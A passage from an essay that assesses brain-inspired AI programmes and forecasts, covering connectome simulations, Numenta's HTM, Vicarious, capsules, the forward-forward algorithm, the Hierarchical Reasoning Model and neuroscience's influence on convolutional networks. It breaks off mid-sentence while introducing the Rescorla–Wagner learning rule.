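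But the new model's builders drew on the Allen Institute's general databases of cell types and connections rather than copying a particular mouse. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex only at rest. Anton Arkhipov, one of the leaders of the work, reasonably called it "a technical milestone" (GeekWire, 2025).

Fruit flies provide better evidence for the claim that structure can reveal function. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of a fly's brain directly from its connectome. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i as

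wᵢⱼ = W sⱼ nᵢⱼ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses between the two, sⱼ is 1 for an excitatory neuron and −1 for an inhibitory one, and W is a single constant for the whole brain. Twenty synapses from an excitatory neuron thus have a strength of 20W. When the researchers activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model activated the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. Nobody had trained it to do this.

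In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. Its video shows the virtual fly walking to food, grooming itself and eating. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the program passes information between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands out of a fly's brain, and the program uses a few of them to set the virtual fly's speed and direction or start its grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The model makes little use of visual input and does not learn, and Eon warns against treating it as proof that structure alone is enough.

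Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington then showed that the walking proved little. They connected a model of the roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result, which they called a digital sphinx, also walked. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes researchers who suspect that a randomly wired brain would do as well. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that his company's fly was not a full copy.

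A map of a male fly's whole central nervous system drew wide attention in September 2026. It contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The map includes the nerve cord that links the brain to the legs and wings, so modellers no longer have to guess that part of the wiring. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of these demonstrations did not run a complete loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration admitted that it was overtrained on a single song and made little use of its visual input.

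Mineault also gives a reason for caution in extending the fly results to mammals. Fly brains are wired much the same from one individual to the next, and this wiring determines much of what flies do. Learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex, so a model that omits it loses more when representing a mouse or a person.

### Infrastructure or forecast

Defenders of the Human Brain Project say that critics have judged it by the wrong standard. Markram told *The Atlantic* in 2019 that he had never set out to build an artificial intelligence, only a place for scientists to run experiments without an animal. Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director, said that a shared research infrastructure had been part of the plan from the start. On this view, the project was a research tool and does not count as a failed AI forecast.

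This defence holds for the project after 2015, when it promised tools and delivered them. It is partly right about the years before, since Markram was already describing a facility in 2011. It does not hold for his 2009 promise of a hologram that could talk to an audience, which would have been an artificial intelligence whatever he called it. He also spoke of robots with cognitive skills. Christoph Ebell, who became the project's executive director, told Scientific American that Markram had told European officials "exactly what they wanted to hear".

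| Forecast or target | Direction | Date | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: human emulation before mid-century, if electrical models are enough | Open | Open | Open |
| Markram, 2009: a simulated human brain that can talk, within ten years | Wrong so far | Wrong | Does not apply |
| Modha, 2009: human-scale simulation in nearly real time may be possible in 2019 | Right on size, not on speed | Size early, speed late | Right on size |
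| Human Brain Project, 2013: the whole human brain simulated by 2023 | Not reached | Wrong | Does not apply |

Only Markram's 2009 promise clearly claimed that brain simulation would produce general intelligence. Modha's forecast was about computers, and he got the simulation's size right because supercomputers kept growing as he had expected. He had also said that nobody knew how to wire a simulation of that size so that it could think.

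## Turning theories of the cortex into learning algorithms

While Markram wanted to copy the brain without first understanding it, other researchers wanted to understand the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, well enough to write down its learning algorithm and leave out most of the biology. A child can recognise a new animal after seeing it once or twice, but the neural networks of 2012 needed hundreds of labelled photographs. These researchers inferred that the brain has a better learning method than backpropagation, and that whoever found it would overtake deep learning. In 2014 the inventor Jeff Hawkins expected to finish this work in less than five years.

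Nobody has fully turned a theory of the cortex into a learning algorithm, and no algorithm derived from such a theory has beaten backpropagation on general tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent much of his career looking for one, concluded in 2023 that backpropagation might be better than whatever learning method the brain uses.

### Hawkins and the common cortical algorithm

Hawkins made his name with the PalmPilot, a handheld organiser, but MIT Technology Review's *That's Not How My Brain Works* (1999) already reported that his larger ambition was to work out how the brain functions. In 2002 he founded a neuroscience institute, and in 2004 he published *On Intelligence* with the science writer Sandra Blakeslee. According to CIO Insight's *Emerging Tech*, he believed his theory was the missing link in creating truly intelligent machines. He founded the company Numenta in March 2005 to build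 them.

His starting point was a 1978 proposal by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle that every part of the cortex runs the same basic procedure. Mountcastle suggested this because the cortex looks much the same everywhere, whether it handles sight, hearing or touch. An experiment that Mriganka Sur's laboratory reported in 2000 gives the idea some support. When surgeons rerouted signals from a newborn ferret's eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part developed cells that responded to the orientation of lines, as visual cortex does.

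Hawkins argued that the cortex's procedure is to memorise sequences of patterns and constantly use them to predict what will come next. He saw intelligence as mainly this ability to predict, and thought a machine that ran the same procedure could learn any subject.

Jeff Hawkins made his boldest forecasts as deep learning was taking over. In March 2014 he told The Register (2014) that deep learning refined old technology based on an oversimplified model of the neuron, and that the industry's focus on computer vision was a dead end. That September he explained to an interviewer why he expected his approach to eventually overtake the others, including deep learning. 33rd Square's *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim* (2014) quotes him on the principles of the cortex: "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe."

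### How hierarchical temporal memory works

Numenta's algorithm is called hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). It processes a stream of data one item at a time. In a typical set-up it has 2,048 columns of 32 cells each, and it treats each new item as follows:

1. An encoder turns the item, such as a temperature, into a long row of ones and zeros in which similar values share many ones.
2. Each column has connections to a random part of this row and counts how many of them lead to a one. The 40 columns with the highest counts win.
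3. In each winning column, any cell that had predicted this moment fires alone. If no cell had predicted it, all 32 fire.
4. Every cell also has branches that watch other cells. If enough of the cells that one branch watches are now firing, the branch's owner predicts that it will fire next.
5. The program strengthens connections that led to a correct prediction and weakens those that led to a wrong one.

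The cells within a column represent context. Suppose an office building uses 40 kilowatts at 7 a.m. on both Monday and Saturday, but use climbs afterwards only on Monday. The same 40 columns become active on both mornings, but different cells fire inside them because different readings came before, and these cells lead to different predictions. With a choice of 32 cells in each of the 40 columns, the network has 32⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways to represent one reading. Confusion is also unlikely, because two random sets of 40 columns out of 2,048 share on average only 40 × 40 / 2,048 ≈ 0.8 columns.

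HTM can therefore report surprises. If A is the set of winning columns and P the set that contained a predicting cell, the anomaly score is

1 − |A ∩ P| / |A|

If 30 of the 40 winners predicted the reading, the score is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. Numenta's software raises an alarm when recent scores are unusually high for that data stream.

HTM learns locally and continuously. A Numenta engineer told MLconf that it learns from every new data point, but that the theory includes no notion of exploring an environment or improving movement within it. HTM also has nothing like backpropagation's error signal. A column learns which inputs tend to occur together but gets no feedback on whether the resulting feature helps with a task, which makes it hard to train many levels to work together. Although HTM stands for "hierarchical temporal memory", the version that Numenta tested on anomaly detection had only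 one level.

### What Numenta delivered

In 2015 Numenta released a benchmark it had designed for detecting anomalies in streaming data. It contains 58 series, such as server loads and taxi demand, and gives more credit for early detection. A detector that flags nothing scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Numenta's own HTM scored about 70, well above Twitter's detector at 47, but a much simpler program that memorised recent contexts also scored about 70. In 2021 Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh criticised this and several other benchmarks for containing mislabelled and trivially easy anomalies.

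Numenta then shifted its business towards the technology Hawkins had dismissed. From 2019 its engineers applied one idea from the cortex to ordinary deep networks, keeping only a few units active at a time. In 2023 the company launched a product for running transformers faster on Intel processors.

Hawkins revised the theory in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), arguing that the cortex has about 150,000 columns and that each learns complete models of objects. A column stores what it senses together with where on the object it senses it, using a map called a reference frame. One fingertip touching a curved surface could be on a mug or a ball. If it moves five centimetres and touches a handle, that rules out the ball. Several fingers can identify the object without moving, because their columns combine information about which objects are possible, a process Hawkins calls voting. He wrote that he did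 not believe truly intelligent machines could be built without such maps.

The Thousand Brains Project is turning this theory into open-source software. Numenta began the project in 2024 with money from the Gates Foundation, and it became an independent non-profit in 2025. Its system, named Monty after Mountcastle, moves a simulated sensor over an object and rules out possible matches as it goes. In 2025 the team reported that Monty could recognise 77 household objects and their orientation after little training, and could learn new ones without forgetting the old. These abilities are useful for a robot, but they do not bear on language, mathematics or programming, where mainstream machine learning has advanced most.

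According to *Life with Machines Ep. #14*, a podcast summary on the vendor Lenovo's site, Hawkins still calls deep learning fancy pattern matching and argues that real intelligence will come only from understanding how the brain works.

### Vicarious

Dileep George, a co-founder of Numenta, left to start Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010. Its investors included Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. In 2013 the company announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. Its researchers published the method in *Science* in 2017.

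They called it a recursive cortical network. It borrowed several features of the visual cortex, including separate treatment of outlines and surfaces, and sideways connections that keep neighbouring pieces of an outline consistent. The network represents a letter as a hierarchy of outline fragments, each of which can shift slightly. It first works upwards from the image to identify letters that might be present, then works downwards to check how well each candidate accounts for the outlines, so that overlapping letters compete for the same piece of line.

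The network solved 67% of Google's reCAPTCHAs after training on about five clean examples of each character. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve 1%. A deep network reached 90%, but it needed a training set about 50,000 times larger, and its accuracy fell to 38% when the researchers spaced the letters 15% further apart. The wider spacing did not reduce the cortical network's accuracy.

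No other result in this line of work comes as close to what its advocates had promised. But much of the efficiency came from what the designers had built into the model. It was made of outlines, which suits letters because they are little more than outlines, and Vicarious never showed comparable results on ordinary photographs. The company turned to warehouse and factory robots. In 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Alphabet, bought it for a reported $100 million, less than investors had put in. George and some of the researchers went to DeepMind.

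### MICrONS

IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded a similar effort. Its programme, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), began in 2016 with about $100 million for five years. Three teams were to record and map a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex, work out which computations its circuits perform, and build those into algorithms. IARPA wanted the algorithms to match people at tasks such as recognising an object from a single example.

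The mapping succeeded, and in April 2025 the researchers published a wiring diagram of a piece of mouse visual cortex containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. They also published recordings of about 75,000 of its neurons, made while the mouse watched videos. They found, for instance, that neurons that respond to similar features tend to connect to each other.

MICrONS contributed much less to machine learning. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues, from one of its teams, trained an image network to represent pictures somewhat as mouse cortex does, which made it modestly less sensitive to noise on small grey images. Most of the help went from machine learning to neuroscience. Deep networks did much of the tracing, and the best model of how the recorded cells respond is a deep network trained by backpropagation.

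### Hinton's capsules

Hinton had done more than almost anyone to establish deep learning, but he distrusted it as a model of the brain. HITB's *Google’s AI Wizard Unveils a New Twist on Neural Networks* quotes him as saying, "I think the way we're doing computer vision is just wrong", though he conceded that that approach worked better than anything else.

He objected that convolutional networks detect parts without keeping good track of how the parts fit together. He argued that people see an object by imposing a frame on it and placing the parts within that frame. In 2017 he, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst proposed capsules, small groups of units loosely modelled on columns of the cortex. A capsule outputs a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's length represents the probability that a part is present, and its direction represents the part's position, size and angle.

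Capsules in one layer predict the outputs of those in the next. A mouth at a certain angle implies a face at a certain angle, and so does a nose. If the predictions agree, the face is probably real. The network measures this by a procedure called routing by agreement. Suppose the mouth and nose capsules both predict the vector (1, 0) for "face", but their predictions for "house" are opposites, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). At first each sends half its output to either candidate. The sum for the face is (1, 0) and the sum for the house is zero. A squashing function then turns a sum of length s into a vector of length

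s² / (1 + s²)

which gives 0.5 for the face and 0 for the house. Because both predictions match the face's output, each part now sends more of its own output there, 62% instead of 50%. The sum grows to 1.24 and the face's vector to 0.61. After a few rounds the face has won.

Capsules were good at separating overlapping handwritten digits. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10 their error rate was 10.6%, several times that of the best convolutional networks of the day. Routing also ran slowly. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported in 2019 that neither GPUs nor Google's own chips handled it well, which makes capsules another candidate victim of the hardware lottery. From 2020 transformers began to displace convolutional networks in vision, and capsules played no part in that. (The networks that used them had, in any case, learned their weights by backpropagation.)

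### The forward-forward algorithm

In late 2022 Hinton proposed replacing backpropagation. He told Radical Ventures, an investment firm he had backed, that it was hard to see how the brain could use backpropagation, because a brain watching a continuous scene cannot stop to run its network backwards. The method also requires exact knowledge of what every unit computed in the forward pass, so it needs digital hardware that uses a lot of power.

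The forward-forward algorithm makes two forward passes instead. One uses real data and the other uses false data, for instance an image with the wrong label attached. Each layer has its own score, called goodness, which is usually the sum of its squared outputs:

G = h₁² + h₂² + …

The layer judges the data to be real with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(G − θ)))

where θ is a threshold. If its outputs are 1 and 2 and the threshold is 4, then G is 5 and the probability 0.73. For real data the layer adjusts its weights to raise G, and for false data to lower it. No error passes between layers. Hinton suggested that the brain might run its false data during sleep.

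He hoped this would make "mortal computation" possible, in which a cheap analog chip would learn to exploit its own quirks and run a large model on a few watts. What the chip had learned would be lost when it failed, because its weights would not work on another chip. His example was a toaster with the abilities of GPT-3.

How far the Forward-Forward algorithm trails backpropagation depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) reports almost no gap on handwritten digits and a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Newer variants have narrowed the gap. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) reports one that reaches about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with roughly 59% for the original. A version of that variant trails a backpropagation network with the same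 structure and training recipe by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 5.9 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories.

*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) gives two reasons why the method falls further behind as networks get deeper. All the layers learn at once, so each adapts to inputs that the layers below keep changing, and the error stops falling at a certain level. Deeper layers also come to represent different inputs in nearly the same way, which leaves them little new to learn. Backpropagation avoids both problems because it adjusts every layer to reduce one shared error. The proofs cover only networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. The paper leaves open whether the error floor is unavoidable, though in its experiments training slows to a plateau as predicted.

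Other researchers have kept a backward signal but removed its least plausible feature, the requirement that feedback weights exactly mirror the forward weights. If e is the error at one layer and W its matrix of weights, backpropagation sends Wᵀe to the layer below (scaled by the slope of each unit's function). Feedback alignment instead sends Be, where B is a fixed random matrix. This works on simple tasks because the forward weights gradually adapt until the random feedback becomes useful. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that it falls far behind backpropagation on ImageNet. Etter reports that a variant whose feedback weights copy the signs of the forward weights, but not their sizes, has come close to backpropagation on ImageNet in some tests. Predictive coding can match backpropagation's weight changes exactly, but only if the network settles through many rounds of messages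 for each example. These alternatives thus tend to do better the more closely they reproduce backpropagation.

Etter takes a hopeful view of such failures because he thinks they often reflect how little neuroscientists yet understand about the brain's computations. This may be true, but any failure could be explained this way, so no result could count against the theory. The explanation also gives no reason to expect the missing knowledge by a particular date.

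### Why Hinton changed his mind

Within months of presenting the forward-forward algorithm, Hinton reversed his view. He explained why in an interview at a conference in May 2023, two days after *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (Brown) summarises the interview. Hinton discussed the same points in October at an MIT panel, which CBMM (2023) recorded.

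He had been thinking about analog computers as a way to save energy, and this made him notice an advantage of digital ones. Thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each train on different data and then pool their weight changes, so each copy gains what all of them have learned. Brains can't do this because no two are wired alike. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which carry far less information than an update to a trillion weights.

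He also argued that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's, because language models seemed to store far more knowledge in far fewer connections. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he put the largest language models of the time at a trillion at most, yet they seemed to know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. At the panel he said he had believed for 50 years that making AI more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but "I no longer really believe that." He now suspected that digital intelligence was a superior form that could not have evolved because it uses too much energy.

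The capacity argument is weaker than it looks. Much of the brain handles seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, and no human has read more than a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model. Brains also have many connections relative to the data they receive, while language models have few. A person lives for roughly two billion seconds, so the brain has some 50,000 connections for each second of experience. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 40 for each weight. Backpropagation may well be better at packing a lot of data into few connections, and the brain's method better at learning from little data with many connections.

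Hinton also disputed the brain's advantage in learning from little data. He thought an MIT student should be compared with a large language model that already knew a great deal, rather than with an untrained network, as people used to do. He expected the student and the model to need similar numbers of examples to learn a new task. In a later conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that nobody knows how the brain gets the information it needs to decide whether to strengthen or weaken a connection. He was therefore comparing a known learning method with an unknown one that he could judge only by its results.

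### A worked test: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released a small model with a design explicitly inspired by biology, and other researchers tested which of its features mattered. Few brain-inspired systems have been examined so thoroughly.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, started from the observation that a transformer has a fixed number of layers and therefore a fixed number of steps in which to think before it writes each word. They looked to the brain for a way to get more depth. In the cortex, higher areas work slowly and lower ones quickly, and signals pass repeatedly between them. Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a slow module H for planning and a fast module L for details, each with its own internal state z:

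z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) at every T-th step

where x is the puzzle. Both f's are small transformers. An outer loop feeds the result back in up to 16 times, so that the model can keep revising its answer. Training uses backpropagation through only the last step of each module. Wang and colleagues justified this shortcut partly by its lower memory use and partly by its greater biological plausibility.

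The model had 27 million weights. It scored 40.3% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, in which a solver has to infer a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. Wang and colleagues saw the potential for "a transformative advancement toward universal computation". They also compared the model with a mouse. A measure called the participation ratio,

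(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λ's are the variances of the activity along its independent directions, counts how many directions a network really uses. It is 4 for four equal variances and close to 1 if a single variance dominates. After training on Sudoku, the slow module's ratio was about three times the fast one's, and in mouse cortex higher areas exceed lower ones by a factor of 2.25. An untrained copy showed no such difference. The researchers acknowledged that this was only a correlation.

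The foundation that runs the benchmark then tested the model on puzzles it keeps hidden. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the score was 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation called the former impressive for such a small model. Its researchers then removed or replaced one part at a time:

| Change | Effect on ARC-AGI-1 (public puzzles) |
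|---|---|
| Replace both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points |
| Allow one revision of the answer instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on the puzzles used for the test, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
| Use 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

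The two-speed hierarchy for which the model was named therefore contributed little. Most of the gain came from the outer loop and from training on rotated and recoloured versions of the test puzzles' own examples. The model also needed an identification code for each puzzle and could not attempt a puzzle that was not in its training data. Wang and colleagues had also given biological reasons for the outer loop, but ARC Prize notes that it resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that also refines its output repeatedly and learns when to stop.

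*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) removed the biology altogether. Its Tiny Recursive Model is a single two-layer network with seven million weights. The model keeps a current answer and a scratchpad, updates the scratchpad six times, then updates the answer, and repeats. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for its larger predecessor. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that *Less is More* won the competition's first prize for papers.

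Its tests on hard Sudokus are more revealing than the headline scores. The full model solved 87.4% of the puzzles. Giving it two separate networks, as in the original design, reduced this to 82.4%, and splitting the scratchpad into several levels reduced it to 77.6%. Training it with the biologically plausible shortcut, instead of ordinary backpropagation through the whole cycle, reduced it to 56.5%.

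Brain inspiration still deserves some credit, since the tiny model might not exist if Wang and colleagues had not looked to the cortex for a way to make models reason for longer. The theory gave researchers ideas but did not reliably predict which of them would work.

Later studies have mostly confirmed this reading. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes the gains to repetition more than to hierarchy. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting over many altered copies of a puzzle added about 11 points to the tiny model's score, and that without the right identification code it solved nothing. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that few weights do not mean little computation. The tiny model applies its network 21 times per pass and makes 16 passes, so one attempt needs roughly

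7 million × 21 × 16 ≈ 2.4 billion

weight operations for each grid cell, as many as a conventional network 300 times its size, and the voting multiplies this by up to 1,000.

These scores were never overall records. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists a system built on the language model Grok 4 at 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Frontier models have since reached 70 to 80% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder test, according to *ARC-AGI and Small Models*, while the small recursive networks remain in single digits.

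### The bitter lesson

| Forecast | Direction | Date | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins, 2014: the principles of the cortex worked out in under five years | Wrong so far | Wrong | Does not apply |
| Hawkins, 2014: his approach will eventually overtake deep learning | Wrong so far | None given | Does not apply |
| IARPA, 2016: algorithms from cortical circuits will transform machine learning | Wrong so far | Wrong, if the programme's end was the deadline | Does not apply |
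| Hawkins, 2021: only machines with cortex-like maps will be truly intelligent | Open, with no agreed test | None given | Open |

The best-known explanation for this pattern comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress stalls and a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes theirs. Chess programs that searched millions of positions beat those that encoded grandmasters' knowledge, and statistical speech recognisers beat those based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods that improve with computation, namely search and learning.

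Sutton's lesson fits some of these programmes better than others. Vicarious built in a theory of how people see shapes, which worked for letters but did not spread. HRM's designers built in a theory of how people plan, and an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well without it. But HTM assumes almost nothing about its subject matter, and the forward-forward algorithm is as general as backpropagation. These two failed the other half of Sutton's criterion, because they did not keep improving as networks grew, or improved more slowly than backpropagation did. One result is evidence against the lesson. Adding layers to the Tiny Recursive Model made it worse, because with only 1,000 training puzzles, a larger network memorised them.

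Defenders of brain-inspired AI can reasonably reply that the brain is itself a general learner and needs far less data. A child has heard about 100 million words by the age of ten, while Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. The genome is only about a thousandth the size of the model's roughly 800 gigabytes of weights, so evolution can't have made up the difference with stored knowledge and must have supplied a good way of learning.

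Yann LeCun has pointed out that children also see. On his estimate the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

which is more than all the text in Llama's training set. Much of this is repetitive, however, and children born blind learn to speak nearly as well as others, so vision cannot account for most of the gap in language.

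The brain therefore shows that a more efficient learner is possible. It is much weaker evidence that neuroscientists will find the method, or that the method would outperform existing ones once found. A method that needs little data helps most where data is scarce, as it is for a robot handling unfamiliar objects, and least where the internet provides trillions of words. Sutton also argued in 2025 that language models depend too heavily on human text, and that systems which learn from their own experience will eventually replace them.

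## How much mainstream machine learning took from neuroscience

Numenta, Hinton and Sapient all looked to the cortex for a better algorithm, and none of them overtook mainstream machine learning. Advocates of brain-inspired AI often answer that earlier advances in AI came from neuroscience, so the next one probably will too.

The historical claim is partly true. AI took the network of simple connected units and part of the design of image-recognition networks from neuroscience. Animal psychology contributed to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. But these contributions date from the 1940s to the 1970s. Engineers made convolution practical by departing from the biology, and the transformer draws very little on the brain.

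### The argument from history

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The main advances in AI came from neuroscience.
2. Without neuroscience, engineers would have made these advances much later or not at all.
3. Neuroscience still has ideas of similar value to offer, and engineers can tell which ones to use.
4. The next main advance will therefore probably come from neuroscience.

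Advocates of brain-inspired AI usually defend only the claim that past advances in machine learning came from neuroscience. But if engineers would soon have found the same ideas anyway, this history gives them little reason to study the brain for future advances.

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and three colleagues argued in the journal *Neuron* in 2017 that neuroscience had contributed to mainstream machine learning. They traced deep learning and reinforcement learning to the study of brains and animals. Their newer examples included experience replay, in which a program stores past events and trains on them again, much as a sleeping rat's hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, replays the route the rat has just run. They wrote that neuroscience had more often suggested questions and hints than provided finished solutions, and that it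 could also validate an existing algorithm if the same algorithm turned up in the brain.

In the 2022 preprint *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues called neuroscience an "important driver" of progress in AI. The 2023 journal version changed "important" to "essential". The group of 27 included Jeff Hawkins, but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning. The group wrote that findings about the cat's visual system "directly inspired" the networks behind convolutional deep learning, and that reinforcement learning drew on both animal behaviour and neural activity.

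They even credited the brain with inspiring the design of the modern computer. This claim has some basis. John von Neumann outlined that design in a 49-page report in 1945, and the only work the report cites is McCulloch and Pitts's paper on nerve cells, according to an essay in The Transmitter. But von Neumann's design separates memory from computation, which is the feature neuromorphic engineers most want to undo.

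Based on this history, Zador and colleagues predicted that a better understanding of neural computation would "catalyze the next revolution in AI", but they set no date. They proposed measuring progress with an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam as well as a real one does.

Fellous and colleagues concede that the two fields have so far been only loosely connected, and they argue less from history than from what animals can do and AI cannot. A language model's weights stop changing after one long training run, while an animal keeps learning over seconds, hours and years. They also hypothesise that a generally intelligent agent needs a body, since every agreed example of intelligence has one. But every agreed example also has living cells and a metabolism, so one can't tell from these examples which shared features matter.

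### Gershman's reply

AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, and ideas flowed mostly in the other direction, according to Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*

He argues more generally that nobody can infer a computational principle from brain data alone. A recording of a thousand neurons does not show which features do the computing and which are accidents of biology. Researchers need a theory to know what to look for, and they have usually taken it from other fields. Information theory, from communications engineering, led to the idea that sensory neurons encode signals efficiently. Statistical mechanics, from physics, led to models of how a network settles into a stored memory.

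Advocates can reply that they never meant to copy the brain's details. Gershman agrees that inspiration has to be loose, but he thinks this could make the word "inspiration" meaningless, because almost any method resembles the brain in some respect. Researchers also still need a theory to decide which details to transfer.

This is a good objection to the premise that engineers can tell which ideas to use, but it is less convincing as history. Most of the theories Gershman lists came from mathematics and physics, so they don't show that ideas flowed from AI to neuroscience. He also examines only two AI methods closely, convolutional networks and reinforcement learning. For brevity, he sets aside the artificial neuron, which is the strongest example of AI borrowing from neuroscience. Statisticians had been fitting weighted sums to data since about 1805, but the idea of building a thinking machine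 from many connected units came from people thinking about nerve cells.

### Convolutional networks

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Each cell responded to light in one region of the retina, its receptive field. Light in one part of a typical field excited the cell, and light in the adjacent part inhibited it, so the cell responded best to a bar or edge at a certain angle. In 1962 they described complex cells, which respond to such an edge anywhere in a somewhat larger area, and proposed that each receives signals from several of the simpler cells.

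Kunihiko Fukushima turned this proposal into a program, the neocognitron, in 1980. Its layers alternate between detecting features and tolerating small shifts in position, and the units in each successive pair of layers respond to a larger part of the image. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs kept the small receptive fields and the hierarchy, and trained the weights by backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

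Both programs also used weight sharing, which did not come from the cat. All the units that look for a given feature have identical weights, wherever in the image they look. The input to the unit at position (i, j) is

z(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b w(a, b) x(i + a, j + b)

plus a bias, where x is the image and a and b run over a small patch. The weights w do not depend on i or j. If training makes one unit sensitive to a vertical stroke, the same change goes to every other unit of that kind, and the network can then find vertical strokes anywhere.

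Hubel and Wiesel's measurements, as Gershman shows, contradict the idea that cells in the visual cortex are shifted copies of one another. Some receptive fields had long narrow centres with large flanks, others had large centres with slits beside them, and many had flanks of unequal size. The fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Thirty-six cells responded to only one eye and nine to either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also found that receptive fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze. There is also no known way for a brain to share weights, because each synapse is physically separate and a change in one is not copied to thousands of others.

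The first layer of LeCun's 1989 network took a 16-by-16-pixel image and had 768 units, one for each of 12 features at each of 64 positions. Each unit had its own bias.

| Design of the first layer | Calculation | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit sees the whole image | 768 × (256 + 1) | 197,376 |
| Every unit sees a 5 × 5 patch, with its own weights | 768 × (25 + 1) | 19,968 |
| Every unit sees a 5 × 5 patch, with shared weights | 12 × 25 + 768 | 1,068 |

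Small receptive fields, which the cortex has, cut the number of adjustable parameters about tenfold, and weight sharing, which the cortex lacks, cut it another nineteenfold. These reductions mattered because the training set had only 7,291 digits, and a network with far more parameters than examples can easily memorise the examples.

Weight sharing saves more parameters on larger images. The first layer of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest applied 96 features at 55 × 55 positions, and each unit had 363 weights and a bias. Because each feature used the same weights and bias at every position, the layer needed only 96 × 364 = 34,944 parameters. Without sharing, it would have needed about 106 million, more than the 60 million in the entire network.

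Zador and colleagues are right that the visual cortex directly inspired convolutional networks. The networks' hierarchy and their stage-by-stage buildup of tolerance to position came from Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 proposal, and none of the contradictions Gershman lists changes that. But a designer who had copied the cat's visual cortex more closely would have lost most of the gain in efficiency.

It is harder to judge whether engineers needed the research on cat vision. Programs that slid a small edge-detecting filter across an image were common by the 1970s, so engineers could have reached the same idea from those. Later results also suggest that the borrowed structure was a substitute for data. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied a transformer with almost none of this structure to images. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet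 alone, but better after training on about 300 million images.

### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning has a longer connection with animals. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal learns only as much as an outcome surprises it. If V is how strongly the signals present predict food, and λ is the food that actually arrives, then after each trial

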